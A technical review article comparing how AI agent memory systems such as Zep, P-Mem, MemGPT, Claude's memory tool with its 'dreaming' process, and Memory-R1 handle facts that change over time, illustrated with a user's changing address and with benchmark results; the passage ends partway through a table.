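Xu and colleagues report that A-MEM uses about 1,200 tokens per "memory operation". This is probably the number used to answer a question, since it matches the figure they give for answering with GPT-4o. It is therefore unclear how many tokens a write uses.

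### Edits to facts that had not changed

Each neighbour the model reviews is another chance to damage a correct record. If the model wrongly alters 1% of the facts it checks, and its errors are independent, a message with ten neighbours has about a 10% chance of damaging at least one record, and a message with forty has about a 33% chance.

In the original tests, ERASE scored within a point of Fact-RAG on unchanged facts with both models, so its editing did little harm over twelve parts of a conversation. But Li and colleagues warn that errors could compound over tens of thousands of edits, and that a false statement planted in the store would spread in the same way as a true one. When Murshed rebuilt ERASE for a test in 2026, its edits reached the outdated entry but, with the smaller of two models, also altered the neighbouring fact.

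A-MEM's descriptions can also drift from their sources. *BioMem* (2026) tracked the share of notes whose descriptions contained unsupported claims across six biomedical tasks. On one task the share rose from 12% to 44% as A-MEM revised its notes, while on two others it stayed close to zero. Some of the most frequently rewritten notes alternated between supported and unsupported descriptions.

A-MEM keeps the original text in each note, so a model can replace a bad description by writing a new one. If ERASE rewrites a fact badly, a developer can recover the original fact and its history only from a separate copy of the source.

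## Zep and P-Mem: graphs that keep replaced facts

Zep, a commercial memory service, and P-Mem, a research system, both store facts in a graph. As each message arrives, they decide which value is current and keep the one it replaced. Zep dates its facts, while P-Mem also records which value each new one replaced, so that it can restore the old one. By contrast, ERASE keeps an outdated fact only when the model finds no way to rewrite it, and A-MEM keeps every message without recording which one is current.

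### What Zep stores

*Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the service and its open-source engine, Graphiti. The graph has three layers. The bottom layer holds episodes, which are the raw input, such as a chat message with the time it was sent. The middle layer holds entities and facts, with each fact stored as an edge between two entities. The top layer holds communities, which are clusters of closely connected entities with a summary written by a language model. Each fact links to the episodes it came from, so a program can trace "Maya lives in York" back to the message where Maya said it.

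Every edge has room for four timestamps, which Zep's *Facts*, a page of the company's documentation, defines:

| Field | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| valid_at | When the fact became true in the world, as far as Zep can infer |
| invalid_at | When it stopped being true |
| created_at | When Zep stored the fact |
| expired_at | When Zep marked it as no longer valid |

The first two fields record when a fact was true, and the last two record when the system held it as true. Database designers call this a bi-temporal model. Suppose Maya writes on 20 June that she moved to York on 1 June. The Leeds edge gets an invalid_at of 1 June and an expired_at of 20 June. The graph then shows that she lived in York on 10 June, and that if the agent sent a parcel to Leeds that day, it did so because it hadn't yet heard about the move.

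### From a message to a closed edge

The write path described by Rasmussen and colleagues has five main steps:

1. A language model reads the new message, along with the previous four for context, and lists the entities in it. A second pass looks for missing or invented ones.
2. The program searches for existing entities with similar names or summaries, and the model decides whether any of them is the same thing. This is how "Leeds" in July finds the node from January. If there is a match, the model also updates the entity's name and summary.
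3. The model extracts facts as labelled edges, such as LIVES_IN, each with a sentence stating the fact. It then checks whether an edge between the same two entities already expresses the same information.
4. The model works out the dates. A statement in the present tense gets the date of the message as its valid_at, so Maya's Leeds edge starts in January even if she has lived there for years.
5. The model compares the new edge with related edges elsewhere in the graph. If it contradicts one and their dates overlap, the program sets the old edge's invalid_at to the new edge's valid_at and fills in expired_at.

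The search in step 5 has to be wider than the one in step 3, because "Maya lives in York" and "Maya lives in Leeds" connect different pairs of entities. Zep's *How Graph Creation Works* lists much the same steps for the current service.

Closing an edge can also change its text. In *Beyond Static Graphs*, a Zep blog post on the engine's design, Maria is promoted from junior to senior manager, and Graphiti rewrites the old fact to say that she held the junior post until her promotion. In another example, John says he bought an iPhone in July, then corrects the month to August. Graphiti overwrites the old valid_at, so the July date remains only in the episode.

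Messages don't always arrive in the order of the events they describe. In another of the post's examples, Josh says he divorced Jane last month, then mentions that he married her in 2005. The program compares the two valid_at dates and closes the marriage because it happened first. Rasmussen and colleagues, however, write that Graphiti "consistently prioritizes new information" when it invalidates edges. The difference would matter if, in late June, Maya's agent imported an old email in which she says she lives in Leeds. A program that compared dates would leave the York fact open, but one that prioritized the latest arrival might close it.

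Plans can also lead to wrong dates. If Maya had said in June that she would move to York in August, an earlier version of Zep could have dated the fact to August. Zep's *More accurate fact validity dates* describes a change made in July 2026. A fact about a plan now counts as valid from the time someone states it, and a fact no longer becomes invalid when a soft deadline passes.

### Maya's messages in Zep

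In January, Zep stores the message as an episode and connects Maya to Leeds. Her cycling is harder to store, because each fact needs two entities and the extraction prompt rules out nodes for actions. The model could attach the fact to a node for her bicycle or workplace. Otherwise, the cycling is recorded only in the episode, and the search described in the paper doesn't return episodes.

In June the new York edge closes the Leeds edge, and in July a second Leeds edge closes York. If every step works, and Zep processes each message on the day Maya sends it, the graph ends up like this:

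| Edge | valid_at | invalid_at | created_at | expired_at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives in Leeds | January | June | January | June |
| Cycles to work | January | – | January | – |
| Lives in York | June | July | June | July |
| Lives in Leeds | July | – | July | – |

This record is better than any the earlier systems would reliably produce, but it isn't quite right about York. According to the dates, Maya lived there for a month, but the purchase may have collapsed before she moved in. The dates can't distinguish a fact that ended from one that was never true, and Zep's documentation states that they don't establish that a fact is true.

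Step 3 also makes July risky. The only edge between Maya and Leeds at that point is the closed one from January. The model is told to decide whether the new edge expresses the same information, and the prompt doesn't mention dates. If the model answers yes, the program might never create the second Leeds edge. The York edge could then stay open, for the same reason that Mem0's duplicate check could leave York as the newest address.

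The bicycle edge stays open through June unless the model classifies the move to York as contradicting it. If the model closes the edge, nothing in the July message reopens it, but the agent can still find a dated record that she used to cycle.

### How Zep answers, and how well

Zep searches edges, entities and communities by embedding and by keyword, and can also follow edges outwards from the results. It then ranks what it found and gives the reader each fact with its date range, such as "June to present". A developer can ask for the facts that held on a given date, and the program returns edges that had started by then and hadn't yet ended. According to Graphiti's documentation, a search without a date returns only current facts, but Murshed found that the default search ignores the invalidations.

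Two parts of this read path make less use of the dates. Entity summaries reach the reader without dates, so an outdated summary of Maya looks the same as a fresh one. One optional ranking method favours facts that come up often in the conversation, so it can rank an address Maya had for years above the one she gave last week, because the old address has more mentions.

Rasmussen and colleagues first tested Zep on Deep Memory Retrieval, a set of 500 conversations with one question each. With GPT-4 Turbo, Zep scored 94.8%. MemGPT's published score was 93.4%, and a model that read the whole conversation scored 94.4%. They consider the test too easy because each conversation has only about 60 messages and fits in the prompt.

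LongMemEval was harder, with histories of about 115,000 tokens. GPT-4o-mini built the graph, and two models answered the questions. The scores are percentages judged correct:

| Questions about | GPT-4o-mini, whole history | GPT-4o-mini, Zep | GPT-4o, whole history | GPT-4o, Zep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 55.4 | 63.8 | 60.2 | 71.2 |
| Updated facts | 76.9 | 74.4 | 78.2 | 83.3 |
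| Dates and order | 36.5 | 54.1 | 45.1 | 62.4 |
| Several sessions | 40.6 | 47.4 | 44.3 | 57.9 |
| What the assistant said | 81.8 | 75.0 | 94.6 | 80.4 |

Zep supplied about 1,600 tokens per question and responded in roughly 3 seconds, compared with about 30 seconds when the model was given the whole history. Its overall gain in accuracy is large, but its gain is small or absent on the 78 questions about updated facts, which closing edges should help with most. On those questions, Zep got two fewer right than the baseline with GPT-4o-mini and four more with GPT-4o. Rasmussen and colleagues suggest that weaker models may have trouble understanding the dates. They didn't test a version of Zep that leaves old edges open, so it's unknown how much closing them contributes.

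Zep now reports 90.2% on LongMemEval and 94.7% on LoCoMo, though its LoCoMo figures have been in dispute. Zep's *Agent memory built for production* lists Mem0 slightly higher on LongMemEval, at 90.4%.

### P-Mem: one current value, with a way back

Zep records when a fact stopped being true, but not what should happen if the statement that ended it turns out to be wrong. Qin and Lu designed P-Mem, short for Provenant Memory, to handle that case. It stores each fact in a cell under a key, such as "maya_home_city". The cell contains one current value, the older values, the messages that support each value, and "supersedes" edges from each value to the one it replaced.

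When a new fact arrives, a language model picks one of six operations:

| Operation | Current value afterwards | What happens to the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACCEPT | The new value | The old value becomes "superseded": true once, now out of date |
| CONTEST | The old value, flagged as contested | P-Mem keeps the new value as an alternative |
| REJECT | The new value | The old value becomes "contradicted": it was wrong |
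| REVOKE | The value before the withdrawn one, if there is one | The withdrawn value becomes "revoked" |
| RESOLVE | One of the contested values | The other contested values become "contradicted" |
| NOOP | No change | The new message counts as further support |

ACCEPT and REJECT distinguish a fact that has since changed from one that was wrong to begin with. Mem0's DELETE and Zep's invalidation don't make this distinction. If the model's output is unusable, the program falls back on NOOP.

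All of this depends on finding the right cell, which fails if the extractor files Maya's address under "home_city" in January and "current_residence" in June. To catch such cases, P-Mem uses embeddings to find the existing key most similar to each new one. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.72, P-Mem has a language model classify the two key names as "same" or "different". On the test stream where the extractor had created 346 cells for 239 facts, this reduced the total to 307, removing about a third of the surplus, and cut the rate of stale answers from 9.4% to 4.7%. The comparison has to use the names alone. When Qin and Lu included the values, the model merged 2 of 135 pairs, compared with 37 of 133 without them.

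### Maya's messages in P-Mem

The July message contains two statements, that the York house fell through and that Maya is back in Leeds. If the extractor separates them and the model reads the first as a retraction, the cells develop like this:

| After the message in | Operation on her home | Leeds | York | Cycles to work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | ACCEPT | Active from January | – | Active from January |
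| June | ACCEPT | Superseded, January to June | Active from June | Active from January |
| July | REVOKE, then NOOP | Active again | Revoked, June to July | Active from January |

To carry out REVOKE, the program closes York's period, marks the value as revoked and adds a "tombstone" node that records the retraction. It then follows the supersedes edge from York back to Leeds and reopens the January value. Maya's statement that she is back in Leeds now agrees with the current value, so NOOP attaches it as support. If she had retracted two moves in a row, the program would have gone back two steps.

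Zep can end up with the right city because Maya names it. If she had written only "the York house fell through", Zep could close the York edge, but the January Leeds edge would stay closed too, and the graph would have no current address. P-Mem would return to Leeds even though her message didn't mention it.

In July, the model could also choose ACCEPT, and the graph would show that Maya lived in York for a while and then moved back. If it chose REJECT, the graph would show that she never lived there. Her message doesn't make clear which is true, so the model has to guess, and its guess determines how the agent answers if she asks about June.

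None of the six operations handles the bicycle record correctly in June. CONTEST comes closest to marking a memory as doubtful, but it applies only when there is a conflicting value for the same key, and "York" is not a way of getting to work. The record stays active, which is wrong in June but happens to be right in July.

### Fewer stale answers, but not from the stored graph

Qin and Lu ran their main tests with Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On LongMemEval's 78 questions about updated facts, they measured accuracy and the share of answers that gave the old value. The baseline, MemoryOS, retrieves whole chat sessions.

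| System | Correct | Stale answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MemoryOS | 60.3% | 19.4% |
| P-Mem, retrieving single messages | 69.2% | 23.6% |
| P-Mem, dropping superseded messages | 65.4% | 10.9% |
| P-Mem, answering from its cells | 52.6% | 33.3% |

The headline drop in stale answers, from 19.4% to 10.9%, compares another system with P-Mem. P-Mem's filter cut its own rate from 23.6% to 10.9%, or from 13 to 6 out of 55 answers. The filter also lowered accuracy by almost four points because it sometimes removed messages the reader needed.

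The filter also runs after the question arrives. It takes pairs of similar retrieved messages with different dates and uses the model to check whether they give different values for whatever the question is about. If they do, it drops the older message. This is a good technique, but it doesn't demonstrate the write-time commitment that P-Mem was designed to show. When the reader was given only the cells, P-Mem did worse than MemoryOS on both measures.

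Most of the trouble came from extraction. One user mentioned a new figure of $400,000, up from $350,000, in an aside about looking forward to owning a home, and the extractor recorded neither number. A 35-billion-parameter extractor raised accuracy to 61.5% and cut stale answers to 20.4%, but it still spread 20,141 facts over 18,050 cells, so few values had an earlier one to replace. Merging keys more freely cut stale answers to 13.0% but caused some false merges.

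On all 500 LongMemEval questions, P-Mem scored 52.6% without the filter. HippoRAG-v2, a retrieval system that searches a knowledge graph, scored 50.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Using the filter on every question lowered P-Mem's score to 45.6%, because answering a question such as "how many films have I watched?" requires all the answers Maya has given, and the filter treats the earlier ones as outdated. Using a larger model to choose whether to filter, based on the question, recovered most of the loss.

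Writing to memory also uses many tokens. Extraction used about 157,000 tokens per chat history, and reading cells instead of messages saved about 2,300 tokens per question, so it takes around 70 questions to save as many tokens as extraction used.

### Chains of revisions and mistaken updates

P-Mem's most striking numbers come from a test that Qin and Lu built themselves. They took 140 cases from ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and added messages saying that someone had moved an object. Each object moved one, two, four or eight times, with the moves of four other objects mixed in. The agent then had to say where the object was. These are the percentages of correct answers:

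| Moves | P-Mem's cell | Ten retrieved messages | The same, numbered by arrival | Only the right object's moves, in order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 72.9 | 97.9 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 42.9 | 80.0 | 98.6 |
| 8 | 100 | 25.0 | 64.3 | 94.3 |

The often-quoted scores of 100% for P-Mem and 25% for the reader are for eight moves, when the reader gets ten messages sorted by similarity with no sign of their original order. Few deployed systems would leave out the dates. Numbering the messages raises the reader's score to 64.3%, still far below P-Mem, while a 35-billion-parameter reader without the numbers scored only 33.6%. Keeping track of order as messages arrive therefore has a real advantage, at least when the messages follow a template and every move is explicit. When Qin and Lu made a single move harder to infer, reading the original message worked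 slightly better than P-Mem, at 96.4% to 92.9%.

A second experiment with the same objects tested recovery from mistaken updates. The agent learned where an object was, then received a wrong location, and later a message that said the update was an error but didn't repeat the original location. P-Mem restored the original location in every case, but never did so when retention was switched off and the program deleted old values.

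The 0% result is for a cut-down version of P-Mem, not a rival product. Keeping all the messages worked nearly as well as the full P-Mem. Ordinary retrieval recovered the location in 97.9% of cases when the retraction came straight after the error, and in 92.0% when 32 unrelated updates came between them. Mem0 rarely made the mistaken update.

After the retraction, Graphiti never gave the right location as its answer, although every store still held it as a closed edge, because no step in Graphiti's write path reopens an edge. The small model may have hurt Graphiti in general. On another test, Graphiti created 110 edges from 455 facts with the small model, compared with 367 when a 35-billion-parameter model did the extraction. But a better extractor still wouldn't reopen closed edges.

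Zep may have most of what it needs for one. An account of a 2026 conference talk published by AI Engineer describes an invalidation step that records which episodes caused it, so a program could look up which edges the York message closed. According to Zep's *Clearing edge timestamps and replacing attributes*, developers can now clear an edge's invalid_at, so they could reopen the Leeds edge by hand.

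### Conflicts that stay open

An agent sometimes has no basis for choosing between conflicting facts. Qin and Lu tested this with two reports that put an object in different places, with no sign of which was newer or more reliable, and a later message that settled the question. P-Mem flagged the conflict in every case and answered correctly 97.9% of the time after the later message. A reader given the raw messages flagged the conflict almost as often, at 96.4%, but then answered correctly only 57.1% of the time. Graphiti usually picked one report, and kept both valid in 10.7% of cases.

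*TOKI* (Wang, 2026) considers a case where choosing between conflicting entries could harm a patient. The patient's record lists penicillin, and a later entry lists amoxicillin. A memory system could keep the latest entry, keep the one with more evidence, apply a fixed rule such as the hospital's list of approved drugs, or wait for a clinician to confirm. Wang recommends keeping the rejected entry in an audit record whichever method the system uses. Wang also recommends logging the language model's verdict, because the same model could choose differently if it judged the two entries again.

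Cognee, an open-source memory system, has an optional check that links conflicting facts with a "contradicts" edge and keeps both. In an example from Cognee's documentation, the store contains two figures for a budget, and a user gives the highest rating to an answer that mentions the conflict. The rating raises the weight of both figures equally, so it doesn't favor either one. The answer changes only when a new document states that one figure replaces the other.

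### Reading while an update is half finished

Keeping the old value means that an update takes several writes. Zep has to close one edge and add another, and a search between those writes could return two homes for Maya or none. In *Read Boundaries in Agent Memory*, Qiu and Chen (2026) looked for this problem in Cognee, which stores its memory in three databases. By default, an update writes the new content to the graph and the search index, removes the old passages, and then publishes the new source record. A search during an update could return both a passage that places Alice in Seattle and a graph edge that places her in San Francisco.

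Qiu and Chen sent Cognee about 20 searches a second for a minute while a program changed the only document in the store. They ran each version of the test ten times. With three updates spread over the minute, 199 of 12,010 searches (1.7%) returned conflicting versions. With four updates in quick succession, 284 of 12,010 did (2.4%). That is about seven conflicting results per update, which suggests that searches could return conflicting versions for roughly a third of a second each time the document changed. Maya would rarely search during that time on her own, but a company with hundreds of agents reading and writing one store would do so often.

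Rebuilding the document's memory from scratch avoided mixed versions, but left gaps and errors while the rebuild ran. Searching twice and using the second result didn't solve the problem either, because the second search could also run during the update. The extra load also led Cognee to reject thousands of requests.

Two fixes worked. The first is a lock that gives an update sole access to the store. The update waits for searches already under way to finish, and new searches wait until the update is done. The second, epoch validation, uses a counter that is odd during an update and even otherwise. A search reads the counter when it starts and again when it ends. If the number has changed, it discards the result and retries, up to eight times. With either fix, all 24,020 searches during default updates returned complete and consistent results.

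During the bursts of updates, the slowest 5% of searches took at least 1,475 milliseconds with epoch validation and at least 1,185 with the lock, averaged over the runs. For updates, the equivalent figure was 109 milliseconds lower with epoch validation. The lock looks better for an agent that has to answer people quickly.

An update that fails partway can leave old and new passages mixed in the store for much longer than a third of a second. When Qiu and Chen interrupted updates before the old passages were gone, unprotected Cognee returned conflicting versions in all 50 test searches. Both fixes blocked answers until a later update succeeded, and the first retry repaired the store every time. The study used one document, one process and a scripted extractor in place of a language model. It checked what the searches returned but not how a reader would interpret the results.

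## MemGPT and Claude's memory files: the agent edits its own notes

Mem0, ERASE, Zep and P-Mem all run a fixed program on each new message and call a language model for particular steps, such as extracting facts. An agent can instead do this work itself, using tools to read and write notes and deciding during a conversation whether anything needs saving or changing. The model talking to Maya then also judges whether she still cycles to work, so it can use the whole conversation to decide. However, no step guarantees that a new fact will be saved.

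### MemGPT

Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023), in *MemGPT*, built an early version of this design, at a time when the standard GPT-4 could take in only about 140 chat messages. They borrowed the idea of virtual memory, in which an operating system moves data between a computer's main memory and its disk so that programs seem to have more memory than they do. In MemGPT, the context window takes the place of main memory and has three parts:

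- read-only instructions that explain the memory and the functions for using it
- the "working context", a fixed-size block of text for key facts about the user
- a queue of recent messages, which starts with a summary of older ones

Two databases sit outside the context window. Recall storage keeps every message, and archival storage holds longer notes and documents. The model appends or replaces text in the working context by outputting a function call. The program runs the call and returns the result, including any error. The model can make several calls in a row before it replies to the user.

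When the prompt fills about 70% of the window, the program inserts a "memory pressure" warning so that the model can save anything important. When the window is full, the program removes a batch of messages from the queue and writes a new summary from the old summary and the removed messages. The originals stay in recall storage.

This suits Maya's case well. If the working context includes "Lives in Leeds, cycles to work", the model already has the address and the cycling together when the June message arrives, and doesn't need to search for the old record. It could write "Lives in York since June; cycled to work in Leeds, unclear now". None of P-Mem's six operations can record that doubt. The model could also replace Leeds with York and leave the cycling unchanged. Even then, the January message would still be in recall storage.

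But the block has a fixed size, and the agent sees notes in the archive only if it searches for them. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns of "memory blindness", where an agent doesn't know that a crucial fact is in its archive. If the agent had archived the cycling note in spring, it would have had no particular reason to look for it in June.

Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT on Deep Memory Retrieval, a set of chat questions. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 32.1% to 92.5% with MemGPT, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 38.7% to 66.9%. But the baselines had only a lossy summary of the earlier conversations, while MemGPT could search the full text. Zep's developers later used the same questions and found that a model given the whole conversation did slightly better than MemGPT, so most of the gain probably came from access to the original messages. The test doesn't show whether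 the agent's edits helped.

### Letta and sleep-time compute

MemGPT later became Letta, a platform for building agents (*Model-Native Computing Architecture*, 2026). An agent that manages its memory during a conversation makes the user wait. In *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), researchers at Letta and the University of California, Berkeley proposed moving some of this work to the time between conversations, when the model can process the information it already has before the next question arrives. The night after Maya's June message, for example, her agent could reread its notes and work out what else the move might affect.

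The paper's tests, one of which used school maths problems, measured reasoning rather than memory updates. When both methods used the same number of tokens after the question arrived, preparing in advance beat sampling several answers and counting a success if any was right. It could also beat longer step-by-step reasoning, although reasoning without preparation was slightly better at some token budgets. These budgets exclude the tokens used for preparation, so the approach is worthwhile only if later questions use that work.

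### Claude's memory tool

Anthropic gives Claude a folder of ordinary files to use as its memory. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for developers, defines six commands:

| Command | What it does | When it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| view | Lists a folder, or shows a file with line numbers | The path doesn't exist |
| create | Makes a new file | The file already exists |
| str_replace | Replaces one piece of text in a file | The old text doesn't appear exactly once |
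| insert | Adds text at a given line | The line number is out of range |
| delete | Removes a file, or a folder and everything in it | The path doesn't exist |
| rename | Moves or renames a file | The new name is already in use |

Claude only requests these operations. The developer's application carries them out and stores the files wherever the developer chooses, such as on a local disk or in a cloud database. The developer therefore also decides whether old versions are kept after an edit. Claude automatically receives an instruction to look at its memory folder "before doing anything else" and to record its progress, because its context window might be reset at any moment.

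The str_replace command gives some protection because it requires an exact match. If another session has already changed Maya's address, the old text no longer matches, and the edit fails instead of overwriting the newer value. If the text appears twice in the file, the command returns an error listing both lines. But the command checks only the file that Claude names.

Suppose Claude saves Maya's January message in profile.md. In March she orders a bicycle chain, and Claude creates a second file, deliveries.md, with a note about where to send her parcels. The table shows what might happen next, depending on how carefully Claude edits the first file:

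| After the message in | profile.md, brief edits | profile.md, careful edits | deliveries.md |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | Home: Leeds. Cycles to work. | Home: Leeds (said in January). Cycles to work. | – |
| June | Home: York. Cycles to work. | Home: York (said in June; Leeds before). Cycled to work in Leeds; ask about York. | Send parcels to Maya's home in Leeds. |
| July | Home: Leeds. Cycles to work. | Home: Leeds again (said in July; York house fell through). Probably cycles to work. | Send parcels to Maya's home in Leeds. |

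The careful version is about as good as the ideal answers given for Maya at the start. It needs no special operations because Claude can write any text, but the tool doesn't require Claude to be this careful.

In June, Claude replaces "Home: Leeds" in profile.md and gets back a snippet confirming the edit. The snippet doesn't include deliveries.md, so a parcel ordered that month could still go to Leeds. In July, deliveries.md happens to become correct again, and the mistake may go unnoticed until Maya's next move.

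If Claude opened both files in June, it might not know which address was newer. The folder listing shows file sizes but no dates, so the notes have to include the dates. The tool also has no search command, so Claude has to open files one at a time to find other copies. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, makes this easier. Workshop notes from A2X describe an agent on that service running a text search across its memory files. A search for "Leeds" would find the delivery note but miss one that gave only a street and postcode.

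The guide suggests that developers consider deleting files that haven't been accessed for a long time. This limits the size of the store, but like the recency score in *Generative Agents*, it depends on when a note was last used, not whether it is still true. Claude could lose a correct note about an allergy that rarely comes up.

### Dreaming

A separate process, which Anthropic calls "dreaming", revises the notes between sessions. It reads an existing memory store and transcripts of past sessions. According to ZenML's *Context Engineering and Memory Management for Production Agent Systems* (2026), dedicated agents look for patterns in the transcripts and propose changes to memory. They can correct notes, merge duplicates and add things the working agent missed.

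Dreaming writes its results to a new store and leaves the old one unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and reject a bad revision. Managed Agents also saves a new version of a memory file every time an agent edits it, according to A2X. An agent working from the new store would still have only the revised notes.

A dreaming run in late June could read both of Maya's files alongside her messages and find the outdated delivery address. It would also have time to consider the bicycle. But it could learn only what the transcripts contain, so it would miss the move if Maya told her employer and never told her agent. Each revision also rewrites the memory again, and agents that are free to edit their own memory still get worse over long runs.

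### Learning from corrected answers

*The components of agent memory* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports several experiments with Anthropic's own models. One used a database task from Continual Learning Bench, which tests whether agents learn from experience. Claude queried a database to answer a question, received the correct answer, and could then write a note for later. Every question started a new session, so only the notes carried over.

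박정환 (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, gives average scores for three models:

| Model | Without memory | With memory | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |

These are the most informative numbers in the article because each row compares a model with itself. They show that notes helped a lot on this task. The newer models gained less than Opus 5 because they started higher and ended at about the same level.

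机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed account in Chinese, describes how the models' notes differed. The older Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and began marking which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to test its guesses consistently and turn them into rules, recording how it knew each rule was right. A later session can use that record to tell guesses from confirmed facts before deciding what to replace. Most of the updates corrected the models' own mistakes, though, so the task is less informative about how agents update facts that used to be true.

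Instructions about what to write made a large difference. Telling Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 that they had a memory folder was enough for them to benefit from it. When Anthropic told them to record only failures, both lost most of that benefit, probably because a list of failures leaves out the methods that worked and the model then has to rediscover them.

Sonnet 4.6 needed more guidance than Sonnet 5. It read its notes before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten without a reminder. Lorica (2026) reports in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* that more explicit instructions raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641. That model appears to be Sonnet 4.6, which 机器之心 describes as improving sharply when told to read its notes first and test its explanations for wrong answers. So a poor result from an agent that manages its own notes may come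 from its instructions, and the same instructions may not suit the next model.

### Pokémon Red

Anthropic also had Claude play the video game Pokémon Red with a memory folder. The player collects badges by beating a series of opponents, so badges are a rough measure of progress. 机器之心 compare two models after about 10,000 steps:

| Model | Memory files | Badges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 413, in 225 folders | 1 |
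| Claude Fable 5 | 10, including a top-level summary | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, item and character it came across. These records kept going out of date as the game changed, and the model used more and more of its time managing them. At around step 10,000 it started its fourth "master" folder. Over the next 17 steps it created six files and deleted nine without making a move in the game.

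Fable 5 saved plans, routes and rules it had tested, and left out anything the screen would show it again, such as its money and position. After failing to catch a Magikarp, an easy target, with seven balls in a row, it noted that changing the timing of its button presses had worked. Opus 5.5 also kept a small set of notes, and it finished the game.

Storing less is a sensible way to avoid stale values. If Maya's agent can read her calendar, a saved copy of next week's appointments is one more thing to keep up to date. Storing less doesn't work for her address, which the agent may have no other way to check. It's also impossible to tell from the badge counts how much the smaller memory helped, because Fable 5 is a far more capable model and would probably play better with any notes.

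A wrong note caused trouble in another part of the game, Mt. Moon, which the player has to cross from west to east to reach Cerulean City. Claude had recorded that the Pokémon Center, a building it used as a landmark, was on the east side, but it was on the west. When Claude left the building, it concluded that the mountain was behind it and marked the crossing as done. It then dropped off a one-way ledge that led back the way it had come. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude decided it had walked too far west.

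Anthropic ran dreaming on the folder containing the mistake. Claude compared the note with the transcripts, found the error and rewrote it. With the corrected note, Claude went straight back to Mt. Moon and eventually reached Cerulean City. With the wrong note, it fell back three times, retreated to an earlier town and never reached Cerulean.

This shows that a separate review can fix a mistake the working agent keeps building on. But 机器之心 describes only one continuation from each version, so it isn't clear how often dreaming finds such errors or how often it changes a correct note.

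### Wikis built by dreaming

Dreaming can also reorganise information that is spread across many documents. Anthropic tested this on the internal files of Stainless, a software company it bought in May 2026. There were about 350,000 files containing some 420 million tokens. Over 128 sessions, Opus 5 agents built a wiki, a set of linked pages, and checked its claims against the files. Claude then answered 25 questions, with these results:

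| What Claude could use | Grading criteria met |
| --- | --- |
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search alone | 53% |
| Search and wiki after 128 sessions | 61% |

The wiki alone always scored lower than search. Adding the wiki to search raised the score by eight points and saved around 20,000 tokens per question, not counting the tokens used to build it. With 25 questions, eight points equals full marks on two more questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

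The wiki helped more with 24 questions about company mergers, over half of which required facts from several documents. Claude met 87% of the criteria with the wiki and 73% with search alone. The wiki did not clearly help on another legal task, where a search could often find the answer in a single document. For one set of ten documents, the wiki grew to 1.77 times the size of its sources. If a fact is repeated on several pages, each of them needs correcting when the fact changes.

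Information can also be lost when several agents build a wiki together. In a simulated company acquisition, agents overwrote each other's work in a shared table of contract terms. The legal brief that Claude produced from this wiki covered 41 of the 57 facts it needed. Claude then reviewed the failures and changed the instructions so that one agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word. Lorica reports that the new version captured all 57. That score may be inflated because Claude revised the instructions after seeing what went wrong on the same task, but separate pages do remove the cause of the overwriting.

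### Notes that load in every session

Lorica describes an agent system that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but automatically loaded only six memory entries before each puzzle. The right rule was among those six on 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deals with this by loading the start of a file called MEMORY.md, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, into every session. This part works as an index to more detailed notes, much like MemGPT's always-visible block. Dreaming can move important notes into the index and move details out to keep it short. Maya's current address would be worth putting there so that Claude has it without searching. But if the index still listed York after July, every new session would start with the wrong address.

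## Memory-R1 and Supersede: training a model to update memory

Mem0's original prompt told a general-purpose model when to add, change or delete a memory, but nothing in the system checked whether the choice helped later, so the model never got better at choosing. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a bad choice. In a LoCoMo conversation, Andrew has adopted a dog called Buddy and later mentions a second dog, Scout. An untrained model treated the new name as a contradiction, deleted two memories about Buddy, including one about their walks, and added one about Scout. After training, the model kept Buddy and updated the record to say that Andrew later adopted Scout too.

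The paper's introduction makes this look easier than it was by having Andrew say "I adopted another dog named Scout". In the dialogue excerpt, he says only that they "ended up going with 'Scout' for our pup".

Yan and colleagues used reinforcement learning. The model tries actions and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for the results. The training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. People therefore don't have to label the right operation for every message.

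### How Memory-R1 learns from answers

Memory-R1 has two models, a manager that edits the memory store and a separate reader. Training the manager takes four steps:

1. A language model extracts the new information from a message, and the program retrieves related memories.
2. The manager outputs one of Mem0's four operations, along with the text to store.
3. The program applies the edit and passes the updated store to the reader, whose weights stay fixed.
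4. The reader answers a question about the conversation, and the answer determines the manager's reward:

$$R = \mathrm{EM}(y_{\text{pred}}, y_{\text{gold}})$$

EM, or exact match, is 1 if the reader's answer is the same as the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The team tried two training algorithms. PPO trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO, which mostly did better, samples several edits for the same message and compares their rewards:

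$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Edits with a positive advantage $A_i$ become more likely, and those with a negative one become less likely. Suppose the store holds "Lives in Leeds and cycles to work" when Maya's June message arrives, and the training question is "Where does Maya live?" With four invented edits, the scores would be:

| Edit | Reader's answer | Reward | Advantage |
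| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UPDATE to "Lives in York" | York | 1 | +1 |
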